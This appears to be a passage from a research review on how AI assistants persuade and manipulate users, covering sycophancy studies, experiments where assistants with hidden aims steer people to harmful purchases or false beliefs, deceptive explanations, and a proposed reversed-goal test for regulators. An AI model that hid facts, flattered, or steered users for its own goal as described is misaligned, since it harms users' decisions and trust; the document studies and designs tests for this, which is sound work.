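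The insurance example is a simple case of this result. Each belief scores 1 if the choice of question changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. Beliefs between 40% and 60% score 1 and all others score 0, so a string stretched over the graph has a height of 0.75 at the prior of 30%. An assistant that also controlled what users learned could therefore move three-quarters of them to a belief of 40% and the rest to 0%, then use its question to decide whether the first group bought. Users' expected error would fall from 0.21 to 0.18, so the assistant would pass the belief-accuracy criterion.

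Defaults can work in the same way. An assistant might fill in the order form for an insurance policy and tell the user that the policy will start on Monday unless she cancels. She may take this as a recommendation, which changes her belief, but she may also never get round to cancelling. Someone has to choose the default, however, and an employer that enrols its staff in a pension unless they opt out is not obviously manipulating them. The accuracy of people's beliefs doesn't help to distinguish the pension from the insurance.

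Pressure is a clearer counterexample. A user may know that the policy is useless to her and buy it because the assistant has asked eleven times and she wants to get on with her tax return. Her beliefs about the policy are accurate before and after the requests. If nagging can be manipulative, then accurate beliefs are not enough to make persuasion legitimate.

### How flattery affects beliefs

Flattery can also work without changing what a user believes about the product, if she likes the assistant and doesn't want to disappoint it. But flattery doesn't always work. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant advised people on a budget for dealing with flood risk. Making the assistant warmer or tailoring its answers to the user made it less persuasive when done alone, and doing both only made it as persuasive as the plain version. One explanation in the paper is that praise and tailoring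 made the attempt to persuade more obvious.

Agreement is a less obvious form of flattery, and it does change beliefs. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this effect with a puzzle where people must find the rule behind a set of three numbers. The 557 participants first saw 2, 4, 6. For three rounds, they stated a rule and their confidence in it, then saw another set from a chatbot. The true rule was that all the numbers are even. A participant who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits both her guess and the true rule.

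Only 8.4% of participants found the rule when the chatbot chose examples to confirm their guesses, compared with 29.5% when the examples were random sets of even numbers. With a standard version of GPT-5.1, given no instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% found the rule, no better than with the confirming chatbot. The standard version also raised people's confidence about as much as chatbots told to flatter. A user who becomes surer of a wrong rule has a higher Brier error, so the criterion detects this kind of flattery even when every example is true.

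A chatbot can make people more confident without bringing them any nearer the truth, because they mistake how it chooses its examples. Batista and Griffiths show that this happens even to a perfectly rational person if she thinks she is seeing a fair sample when the chatbot is choosing examples to fit her guess.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be a flatterer and try to work out how often it flatters. Far fewer of them end up sure of a falsehood, but some levels of flattery still mislead them more often than an impartial chatbot would. A flatterer that can report only true evidence misleads these informed users more often than one that can invent it, probably because selecting evidence leaves fewer signs of flattery. Averaged over the levels of flattery that she considers possible, an informed user's beliefs are still at least as accurate as if she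 had heard nothing, so flattery looks harmful mainly in comparison with an impartial chatbot, which would have taught her more.

### Persuasion and accuracy in experiments

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI suggest that information persuades better than psychological techniques. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

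The models followed one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

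A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), supports this explanation. When the study limited how much an AI could write, the AI was only as persuasive as a human. The number of claims the AI made accounted for much of its advantage over expert persuaders.

As the models became more persuasive, their evidence became less accurate. This weakens the encouragement that a defender of the belief-accuracy criterion might take from people seeming to respond to evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. In open models, using a second model to pick the reply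 most likely to persuade added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of ones it knows. A company that trains a model only to persuade could therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

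These figures describe what the models said and don't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. When instructed to use information, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which roughly 15 would have been true and 10 false. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which perhaps eight were true and two false. People in the information condition therefore heard more true claims and more false ones, nearly all presumably chosen to support one side. A Brier score can't show whether their opinions improved either, because support for a policy depends partly on values and has no correct answer.

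Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured beliefs about questions that have correct answers. They asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told participants whether each statement was true, sometimes wrongly, and they could change their ratings. Some participants saw only this verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's.

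For news headlines, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation moved beliefs a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively, in the wrong direction. People who did well on a test of careful thinking had no measurable protection. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing, but a false explanation can be logical if it starts from a false premise.

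Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison wasn't in the study's original plan, and honest feedback may have agreed more often with what people already thought, leaving less to change. Even so, the experiment shows that an evaluator shouldn't treat an assistant's influence as legitimate just because it gives reasons. The belief-accuracy criterion works well here because deceptive explanations fail it whatever they look like.

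### Beliefs about the assistant

In several of the cases that the criterion misses, the user's belief about the product is accurate or improving, but she is wrong about the assistant. Bob doesn't know what Anna has left out. The woman whose adviser is earning her trust so that he can lie to her later gets good advice, but she is wrong about his purpose.

People do rely on an assistant's record in this way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for wrong answers to questions that participants had answered with 95% confidence on average. Participants agreed with the assistants 29% of the time. Those who talked with an assistant and had received feedback on earlier questions agreed 67% of the time if the assistant had been helpful, but only 21% if it had been unhelpful. Such trust is usually sensible, which is why an assistant can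 build it by being accurate and then abuse it.

People's beliefs about an assistant's aims also affect how much it can change their opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about political issues. With no notice, it moved their opinions by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points). Nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI anyway. But when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, the shift was only 6.3 points.

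The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so about half of its effect depended on people not knowing its aim and method. That is good evidence that the criterion should include beliefs about aims and methods. It doesn't show that the third group ended up with more accurate views, because suspicious people may also reject true information. It also doesn't show which part of the notice mattered, because participants saw the aim together with the method and the instruction to conceal.

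A workable criterion would therefore cover the belief that settles the user's decision, the main claims the assistant used to influence it, and her beliefs about what the assistant is trying to achieve and what it has left out. Checking the claims detects the invented statistic in the benevolent lie. Checking her beliefs about aims and omissions detects rational manipulation, as well as months of good advice given to prepare for a lie. An evaluator can score some of these beliefs without deciding whether a model has intentions. For instance, the evaluator can ask a user how likely the assistant would be to tell her if she already had sick pay, then check her answer against what it tells other users.

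The steering assistant would pass even this broader criterion if its users knew the 3/7 rule, because they would have no false beliefs about what it hides. That seems reasonable for someone who is openly a salesman, whose customers can ask their employers about sick pay before they buy. It seems less reasonable for an assistant that people use as their own adviser, because they are entitled to its help, not only to a warning that it will withhold some of it. The criterion would also need an exception for honest mistakes, and a separate rule for nagging and for the choice of defaults and questions.

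## What experiments with users have measured

Most experiments on persuasion by AI record how far people's opinions or choices move. Few also record whether those people ended up better informed, or what aims they attributed to the assistant. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, presents studies that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with nearly 100,000 people. She defines influence as convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have, which covers both good teaching and swindling. To tell which of these an assistant's influence resembles, researchers have to choose an informative baseline, vary the assistant's aims, or check users' beliefs against known facts.

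### An assistant or no assistant

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The rest could win £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. They either discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or one of the human advisers, or had no discussion, as a baseline. The money was real, and the researchers deceived no one about whom they were talking to. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

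That could mean the advice had little influence, or that opposite effects cancelled out. The groups also differed in more than the advice, because people who got it stated a preference before the conversation, while the others went straight to their final decision. People may stick to a figure they have already named, which would make the advice look weaker than it was.

Models have much larger effects when researchers tell them to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the institute's largest persuasion study, and they checked the accuracy of what the models said but not of what people then believed. Gausen puts the effect of leading models at 12 to 16 percentage points. In another of the institute's studies, 16,000 people played games in which they had a reason to keep a secret if their partner was an AI. AI systems were better than human players at getting secrets out of them. Because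 the study compared the AI with people attempting the same thing, it measured how skilled the AI was but not how much the players would have told an honest partner.

In a month-long experiment with 3,500 people, researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how hard it tried to form a relationship with the user. People became most attached to versions that tried moderately hard. Over the month, they sought the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but had no lasting benefit. A belief-accuracy test would probably miss these effects, because none of them required a false belief. The reflection baseline might detect them, because few people would choose to want something more as they enjoyed it less.

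### One-sided conversations and one-sided cards

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, gave their control group something to read. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro, and Google reported some of the results when it released that model. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. They then entered one of three conditions:

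- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent facts.
- Information cards: participants read six short arguments or reviews and talked to no one.

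Afterwards, participants gave their final view and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on their investment plan.

The researchers report odds ratios. In the finance experiments, among people who initially preferred the other fund, 35% of those who read the cards switched to the fund the cards favoured, compared with 62% of those who talked to the non-explicitly steered model. The odds of switching were 0.54 to 1 for the cards and 1.65 to 1 for the model, so the odds ratio is about 3. The table gives the ratio for explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards.

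| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing belief became much stronger | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | 1.04, 0.73 |
| Belief reversed | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, 0.79 |
| Agreed to a further step, such as signing a petition | 1.34, 1.25 | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.52, 1.38 | 1.16, 1.02 |

Both versions of the model changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did. Their effects on behaviour were smaller, and clear only for signing petitions and for staking the bonus. In health, the explicitly steered model reversed more beliefs than the cards, but the non-explicitly steered one was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The results also depend on the cut-offs, since someone who moves from 49 to 51 on the 100-point scale counts as having reversed her belief, while someone who moves from 10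 to 45 doesn't.

These ratios don't compare manipulation with honest information, because the cards were one-sided too. A participant whose cards favoured the risky fund read three points for it and three against the safe one. Suppose 50% of people who read an insurance company's slanted leaflet buy a policy, and 60% of people who use its slanted chatbot do. The odds ratio is only 1.5, even if nobody would have bought the policy without either. The health results probably understate the model's influence in the same way, because the health cards, which looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements, changed more minds than the cards in the other two subjects.

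Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success persuasive efficacy, because a conversation can contain honest arguments as well as manipulation. They couldn't score the accuracy of people's beliefs, because the policies had no correct answer and the researchers had invented the funds and supplements as trade-offs between risk and benefit. They tested an assistant that was simply trying to help only in simulated conversations, where another model played the participant. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of that assistant's responses, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering.

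Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to commit money. An evaluator's ranking of the countries would therefore depend on whether they measured beliefs or behaviour.

### A neutral assistant and a best choice

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared assistants that had hidden aims with one that was supposed to help. They asked 233 people to imagine buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. For each situation, the researchers designed four options, one to be best and three to be harmful. One kind of harmful purchase was a suspiciously cheap product, available only for pre-order, from a seller with few or no reviews. Another had a low price but required a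 subscription that would eventually put the buyer over budget.

Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral version of the assistant had instructions to give unbiased help. A second version had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and none for the best one. A third had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

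| Assistant | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the best option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases (35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had only a hidden aim), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

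This design comes closer than the others to separating persuasion from manipulation. Because one option is designed to be best, it can serve as a rough version of the informed baseline, and the neutral assistant shows how a conversation affects people when the AI isn't trying to mislead them. If an assistant moves people away from the option that meets their stated needs far more often when it earns points for doing so, good advice is unlikely to explain the difference.

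Sabour and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that a hidden aim is enough to do harm. They base this on the finding that adding a list of strategies made almost no difference. But they also had both assistants with hidden aims reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, so the comparison with the neutral assistant can't separate the effect of the aim from the effect of that reasoning.

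The neutral assistant was an imperfect baseline too. In the purchase tasks, participants who used it moved to a harmful option nearly as often as to the best one, and the researchers suggest that the model's own biases may have contributed. Participants also weren't spending their own money. The best answer is less certain for emotional problems than for purchases. The researchers chose active coping because it is generally associated with better mental health, but it may not be right for everyone.

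Most people who talked to the manipulative assistants still found them helpful. For purchases, 87% found the assistant with only a hidden aim helpful and 79% the one that also had strategies, compared with 97.5% for the neutral assistant. Without being asked, 13% of those who used the first and 29% of those who used the second mentioned signs that the assistant was trying to influence them. The strategies may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. A company relying on satisfaction ratings would have had little reason to worry about either assistant.

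### Hidden aims in everyday advice

An assistant can also use manipulative tactics for a good cause, such as telling a benevolent lie. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) included this case in an experiment based on PUPPET, their classification of manipulative tactics and aims. The 1,035 British and American participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the statement again.

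The assistant had six versions. Four had a hidden aim and used manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as selling something, collecting personal data or making the user dependent on the AI, and two had a socially beneficial one. The remaining two versions had no hidden aim. In each pair, only one version used the participant's personal profile.

Ratings moved by an average of nearly 16 points in either direction, and a smaller experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same figure. But the median change was close to zero, so much of the average comes from people whose ratings moved a long way. Some of the movement may also be noise, since people who rate a vague statement twice won't always pick the same number. An average that ignores direction can't show whether people moved in the direction the assistant was meant to move them.

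The harmful and beneficial versions draw their tactics from the same list, so comparing them shows what difference the aim makes. The plain assistant has neither the aim nor the tactics, so comparing it with either version doesn't isolate the effect of the aim. The study also can't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, because its statements include "Overworking can improve life outcomes", which is true of some people and some outcomes.

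*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, published in October 2026, tests an interface that exposes an assistant's manipulative tactics. After the conversation, participants said what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. The researchers then told them its hidden incentive, and participants judged the advice again and rated how wrong the incentive was. This is close to asking whether someone would feel manipulated if she knew all the facts. But the researchers also told participants that the assistant had instructions to use manipulative tactics, which may lead some people to reject good advice.

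People can recognise a tactic and still give in to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that measures recognition and compliance separately. Each participant sees 28 messages from an assistant, ten of which contain scripted dark patterns, meaning tricks that push people towards a choice. The researchers record whether the participant flags each trick and whether her next decision goes along with it.

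### Counting manipulative tactics

A company may not be able to estimate how often an assistant changes minds by counting manipulative tactics in its conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge check the conversations about public policy for eight such tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the explicitly steered model and 8.8% of those from the non-explicitly steered one, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded.

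Instructions to manipulate did matter in some of the other experiments. Explicit steering was better than non-explicit steering at strengthening beliefs about investments, and at both strengthening and reversing beliefs about supplements. The researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, because they had validated the judge only on conversations about policy. The frequency of tactics didn't consistently predict success, but some tactics may still work in some settings.

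Results also differed by tactic. Appeals to fear and guilt went with less persuasion, while attacking an out-group or casting doubt on other sources of information went with more. The model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, so the result doesn't show that frightening people backfires. The correlations are exploratory, with no correction for the number of tests. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), an experiment with 120 people, found that appeals to authority had the strongest effect and that people took longest to recover from them. Authority wasn't among the eight tactics in the Google DeepMind study.

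The judge was right about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. When experts reviewed a small sample of that set, their agreement with the judge scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with ordinary people was slightly worse than chance. This gives the sceptics some support, since experts and ordinary people disagreed about which messages were manipulative.

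Shen and colleagues also found at most a weak link between tactics and effects. They scored all 1,035 of their conversations with four published methods of judging manipulation and persuasion, and compared the scores with how far each participant's belief moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.137, where 1 would be perfect). Language models that read the conversation and predicted the participant's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their typical error was still 20 points or more.

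A manipulation detector can work well without predicting belief change, because a lie that nobody believes is still attempted manipulation, and a sound argument can completely change someone's mind without manipulating them. A detector that predicted belief change perfectly would probably be measuring persuasion. A company therefore has to measure an assistant's methods and its effects separately.

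### Chatbots and deliberating citizens

Political opinions are particularly hard to judge because they often have no correct answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore uses deliberative polls as its standard, a practical version of the reflection baseline. These polls record citizens' opinions before and after they discuss balanced material and question experts. If talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is benign.

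The researchers took 65 proposals about taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade, and participants used them as discussion partners.

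After conversations that averaged ten minutes, 44% of the people who had discussed policy said that their views had changed. The average change per person, in either direction, was 0.94 points out of 10 on US politics and 1.30 on chatbots. The average shift on each proposal was positively correlated with the shift in the original poll, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01).

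The travel group showed no significant correlation for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). This suggests that discussing policy mattered, and that answering the questions twice or simply using a chatbot doesn't explain the result. But the travel group was only a third as large, which weakens this evidence because a modest correlation would have been harder to detect.

The chatbot conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together, although deliberation often does. In the original polls, the spread of opinions (measured by the standard deviation) fell by 0.13. After the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 on politics and 0.10 on chatbots, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test,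 that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which opponents in a discussion group are less likely to do.

They warn that similar shifts in opinion may have different causes. Citizens might come to support nuclear power after questioning an engineer, while a chatbot's users might come to support it because the chatbot flattered them. They also say developers shouldn't train models to match the polls. A chatbot might have important information that the citizens never heard, and it would then be wrong to penalise it for moving opinions the other way.

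A correlation across many proposals can also miss manipulation. If a chatbot had the same effects as deliberation but also raised support for every proposal by one point, the correlation would not change. If it manipulated users about a single proposal, perhaps one that would cost its developer money, the other 64 would largely hide the effect. The researchers recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and consider those that benefit the developer especially worrying.

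The six models had similar effects on opinions even though participants rated them quite differently. GPT-5 was rated lower than the others on most qualities, which included how accurate and enjoyable the answers were. Since none of the models had a hidden aim, their similar effects are weak evidence of how they would compare if advertisers or political campaigns instructed them.

### Questions with known answers

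Beliefs are easiest to check against the facts when the question is mundane, such as a person's age. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants look at 160 photographs of faces. For each one, they state a probability about the person's age, see an AI's recommendation, and can then revise their answer. A scoring rule sets their chance of a $6 bonus based on one randomly chosen answer, which gives them a reason to report what they really believe. The researchers can calculate whether the recommendation left each belief closer to the truth. But the experiment tests how people learn from AI and doesn't measure manipulation, because the assistant has nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

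*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* uses questions with known answers and an adviser who argues for a particular side, which may be the wrong one. A second experiment, with 386 participants, adds human advisers, who answered each question themselves before learning which side to argue for. Their answers show the researchers which of them argued for something they didn't believe, so the researchers can separate deception from honest mistakes. They can't do this for the AI because they have no equally good evidence of what it believed.

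### The studies compared

The table lists the studies most directly relevant to the two formal tools. "Aims varied" means the researchers gave different versions of the assistant different goals.

| Study | Baseline | Belief accuracy measured? | Aims varied? | What the result can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | No advice, or a human adviser | No | No | Advice had no detectable average effect on a real donation |
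| Gausen, relationship study | The same AI with weaker or stronger relationship-seeking | No | No, only the strength of one behaviour | An AI's manner can increase attachment without increasing enjoyment |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One-sided information cards | No | Partly: the side varied, but every model had a hidden goal | One-sided conversation often persuades better than one-sided reading |
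| Sabour and colleagues | A neutral assistant | Indirectly, through a designed best option | Yes, together with method | Assistants built to mislead move people to worse choices |
| Shen and colleagues | Assistants with no hidden aim | No | Yes: harmful, beneficial or none | Methods that detect manipulative tactics don't predict how far beliefs move |
| Hewitt and colleagues | A chat about travel, and deliberative polls | No | No | Models with no persuasive instructions shift average opinion roughly as deliberation does |
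| *Learning from an Unknown DGP* | The user's own earlier belief | Yes | No | Whether AI advice makes beliefs more accurate |
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* | The user's own earlier answer, and human advisers | Yes | Yes: advisers argued for right or wrong answers | Whether people can resist a confident adviser who is wrong |

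## Designing a test for manipulation by an assistant

An evaluation could combine the silence baseline, the informed baseline and a change in the assistant's aims, which most experiments with users have tested separately, if at all. Suppose a regulator wants to test an assistant that earns commission on an illness insurance policy. It recruits people whose finances an independent adviser has already checked, so it knows whom the policy suits, and assigns each of them at random to one of four groups:

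- N (no assistant): she decides on her own.
- F (full information): an assistant with nothing to sell gives her a balanced account of every relevant fact that the company's assistant could see.
- A (as deployed): she talks to the company's assistant as its customers do.
- R (reversed): she talks to a copy of the company's assistant that earns its commission when she decides not to buy.

People in group F should have a conversation rather than read a leaflet, because conversations can be more persuasive than text regardless of content. The adviser should also check what the assistant in group F says, since models instructed to be neutral have still steered people towards bad choices.

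### What each comparison estimates

Let B be the share of a group who buy the policy, and C the share who decide correctly. Three differences matter most:

- effect of the assistant = B(A) − B(N)
- shortfall = C(F) − C(A)
- goal effect = B(A) − B(R)

The test measures the assistant's effect against the silence baseline and the shortfall against the informed baseline. The goal effect measures how much users' decisions depend on what the assistant gains from those decisions.

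The table applies these formulas to five assistants. As before, of every 100 users, 30 have no protection, 30 have sick pay but few savings, and 40 have enough savings. The policy suits only the first group. The table assumes that users believe what the assistant tells them and wouldn't buy the policy without advice.

| Assistant | Buy when deployed | Buy when reversed | Effect of the assistant | Shortfall | Goal effect |
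| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells users all the relevant facts | 30% | 30% | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Hides sick pay to make sales | 60% | 0% | 60 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| Is honest but has seen only bank statements | 60% | 60% | 60 points | 0 | 0 |
| Misreads every contract as offering no sick pay | 60% | 60% | 60 points | 30 points | 0 |
| Tells everyone that the policy suits them | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 70 points | 100 points |

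Three of these assistants sell to the same 60 users. The assistant that has seen only bank statements has no shortfall, because group F also hears only about savings. The one that misreads contracts has a shortfall but no goal effect, which suggests a mistake. The one that hides sick pay has both, which is good evidence of manipulation.

The goal effect has two parts:

B(A) − B(R) = [B(A) − B(F)] + [B(F) − B(R)]

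For the assistant that hides sick pay, the calculation is 60 = 30 + 30, because the deployed version sells to 30 people too many and the reversed version to 30 too few. If a company is open with customers only because openness sells best, the calculation might be 30 = 0 + 30. Its current customers decide correctly, so a regulator would have little reason to act, although by Klenk's definition the company is still manipulating them.

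Testers should also calculate each difference separately for users the policy suits and users it doesn't, because opposite effects can cancel out in the totals.

### Beliefs, aims and second thoughts

Before and after the conversation, each participant estimates the probability that the policy suits her and the probability that she has sick pay. Testers measure the error in these estimates with the Brier score. If E is a group's average error, E(A) − E(N) is positive when the assistant left people worse informed than silence would have, and E(A) − E(F) measures how much less accurate they were than group F. When users treat a steering assistant's recommendation as certain, these differences are 0.09 and 0.30 for the belief about whether the policy suits them.

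A trial should measure both beliefs and decisions, because the results can differ. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans judge statements before and after reading an AI's reply. They recorded whether each person changed sides and how far the person's belief moved towards the AI's position. Very confident replies moved beliefs but made fewer people change sides than moderately confident replies did. Some participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it took. Researchers should therefore also ask participants what they think the assistant recommended.

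To measure beliefs about the assistant's aims, testers can use the question about how likely the assistant would be to mention sick pay. If a participant answers 90%, but the assistant mentioned it to nobody who had sick pay, her error is 90 percentage points.

At the end, each participant learns which relevant facts her assistant left out, and decides again. She then learns why it left them out, and decides once more. The steps are separate because someone who hears only that an assistant had a hidden motive may reject good advice along with bad. Let W be the share of buyers who withdraw. Some people change their minds whenever anyone asks them again, so testers should use W(A) − W(F). When an assistant hides sick pay, half of its buyers should withdraw as soon as they learn about it. Someone who bought because of a benevolent lie might keep the policy but still feel manipulated, so testers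 should also ask participants whether they feel manipulated.

### Running the reversed-goal test

If the assistant's goal comes from its written instructions, testers can reverse the goal by changing a few lines. If the company trained the assistant to sell, the company has to train a second copy with a reward for each user who declines. All the other rewards, such as those for accuracy and clarity, must stay the same. A regulator would need the company's cooperation to train this second copy.

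If the reversed copy ignores its new instructions and keeps selling, groups A and R will buy at the same rate, and the assistant will appear to pass the test. Testers can check for this by asking both copies to write an openly one-sided leaflet for their employer. The deployed copy should argue for the policy and the reversed copy against it.

Testers can also compare the copies without recruiting anyone. They give both the same customer's file and opening question, repeat this for hundreds of customers, and record which facts each copy mentions. A simple score is

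slant = share of facts against buying that it omits − share of facts for buying that it omits.

The score should include only facts that could change an informed person's decision. If a customer has sick pay but few savings, an assistant scores 1 when it hides the sick pay to make a sale. Its reversed copy, which mentions the sick pay but leaves out the low savings, scores −1. An assistant that is brief but fair should score close to zero in both versions. This comparison takes few resources and detects omissions even when they made no difference to the sale, but it can't show whether an omission misled anyone.

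Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, ran a similar comparison with simulated courts. They split transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence. A script presented these to a language model in three rounds, starting with the evidence that most favoured conviction (the prosecution's order) or least favoured it (the defence's order). After the first round, GPT-5, told to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases in the prosecution's order and 22% in the defence's.

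The gap between the two courts isn't a bias, because they had seen different evidence by then. A Bayesian court that had seen all the evidence would reach the same verdict whichever order it came in. Cheng and colleagues found that the models departed from this standard even when instructed to follow it. An assistant could therefore have a goal effect by choosing what to mention first, even if it left nothing out.

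### Handling redundant causes

Comparing the four groups misses an assistant's influence on people whom something else would have misled anyway. Testers can detect some of this influence by controlling the other source. In the earlier example, the assistant misled 60 users but had a measured effect of only 20 purchases, because advertisements would have misled the other 40. With the advertisements blocked, the measured effect would be 60. The difference, 60 − 20 = 40, is the number of users whom either source alone would have misled, provided that nobody needed both to be convinced. This method takes twice as many groups, and testers can't block every other influence, such as friends and salesmen.

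Testers can also ask each participant to list her reasons for the decision, and where she heard them, before she learns what the assistant left out. If she cites an invented statistic that appears in her transcript, the lie probably contributed, even if she would have bought the policy without it. People don't always know what persuaded them, so testers should check participants' answers against the message logs and the times of their decisions.

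Reviewers who check the assistant's claims in the transcripts will also find benevolent lies, such as an invented statistic. These lies don't add to the shortfall because the buyers make the same decision as group F. Reviewers should read a random sample of all conversations, including those with people who didn't buy.

### Persuasion games between language models

Trials with people are slow, so researchers have also had language models try to persuade each other. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the persuading models with the theoretical optimum in three standard games played in ordinary language. One was the courtroom game, where the prosecutor's best strategy is the 3/7 rule. The others involved recommendation letters and police patrols. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted each player's instructions, including the tone and level of detail, to help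 it do better against the other player.

After ten rounds of adjustment, the players could gain only about 0.1 by switching strategy, compared with the 1 that a conviction is worth to the prosecutor. When the same pair played repeatedly, the sender started out fairly honest, lied more once lying benefited it, then lied less after the receiver began to ignore it. So language models can find strategies close to the theoretical ones, at least when an algorithm searches for them.

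Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested seven models as senders, without that kind of search. Each tried to move a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, towards supporting a claim taken from online debates and similar sources. The 475 tests measured support on a seven-point scale. The average gain from a single message ranged from 0.01 points for Mistral-7B to 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1. Over three rounds, the gains were 1.27 points for DeepSeek-R1, 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o.

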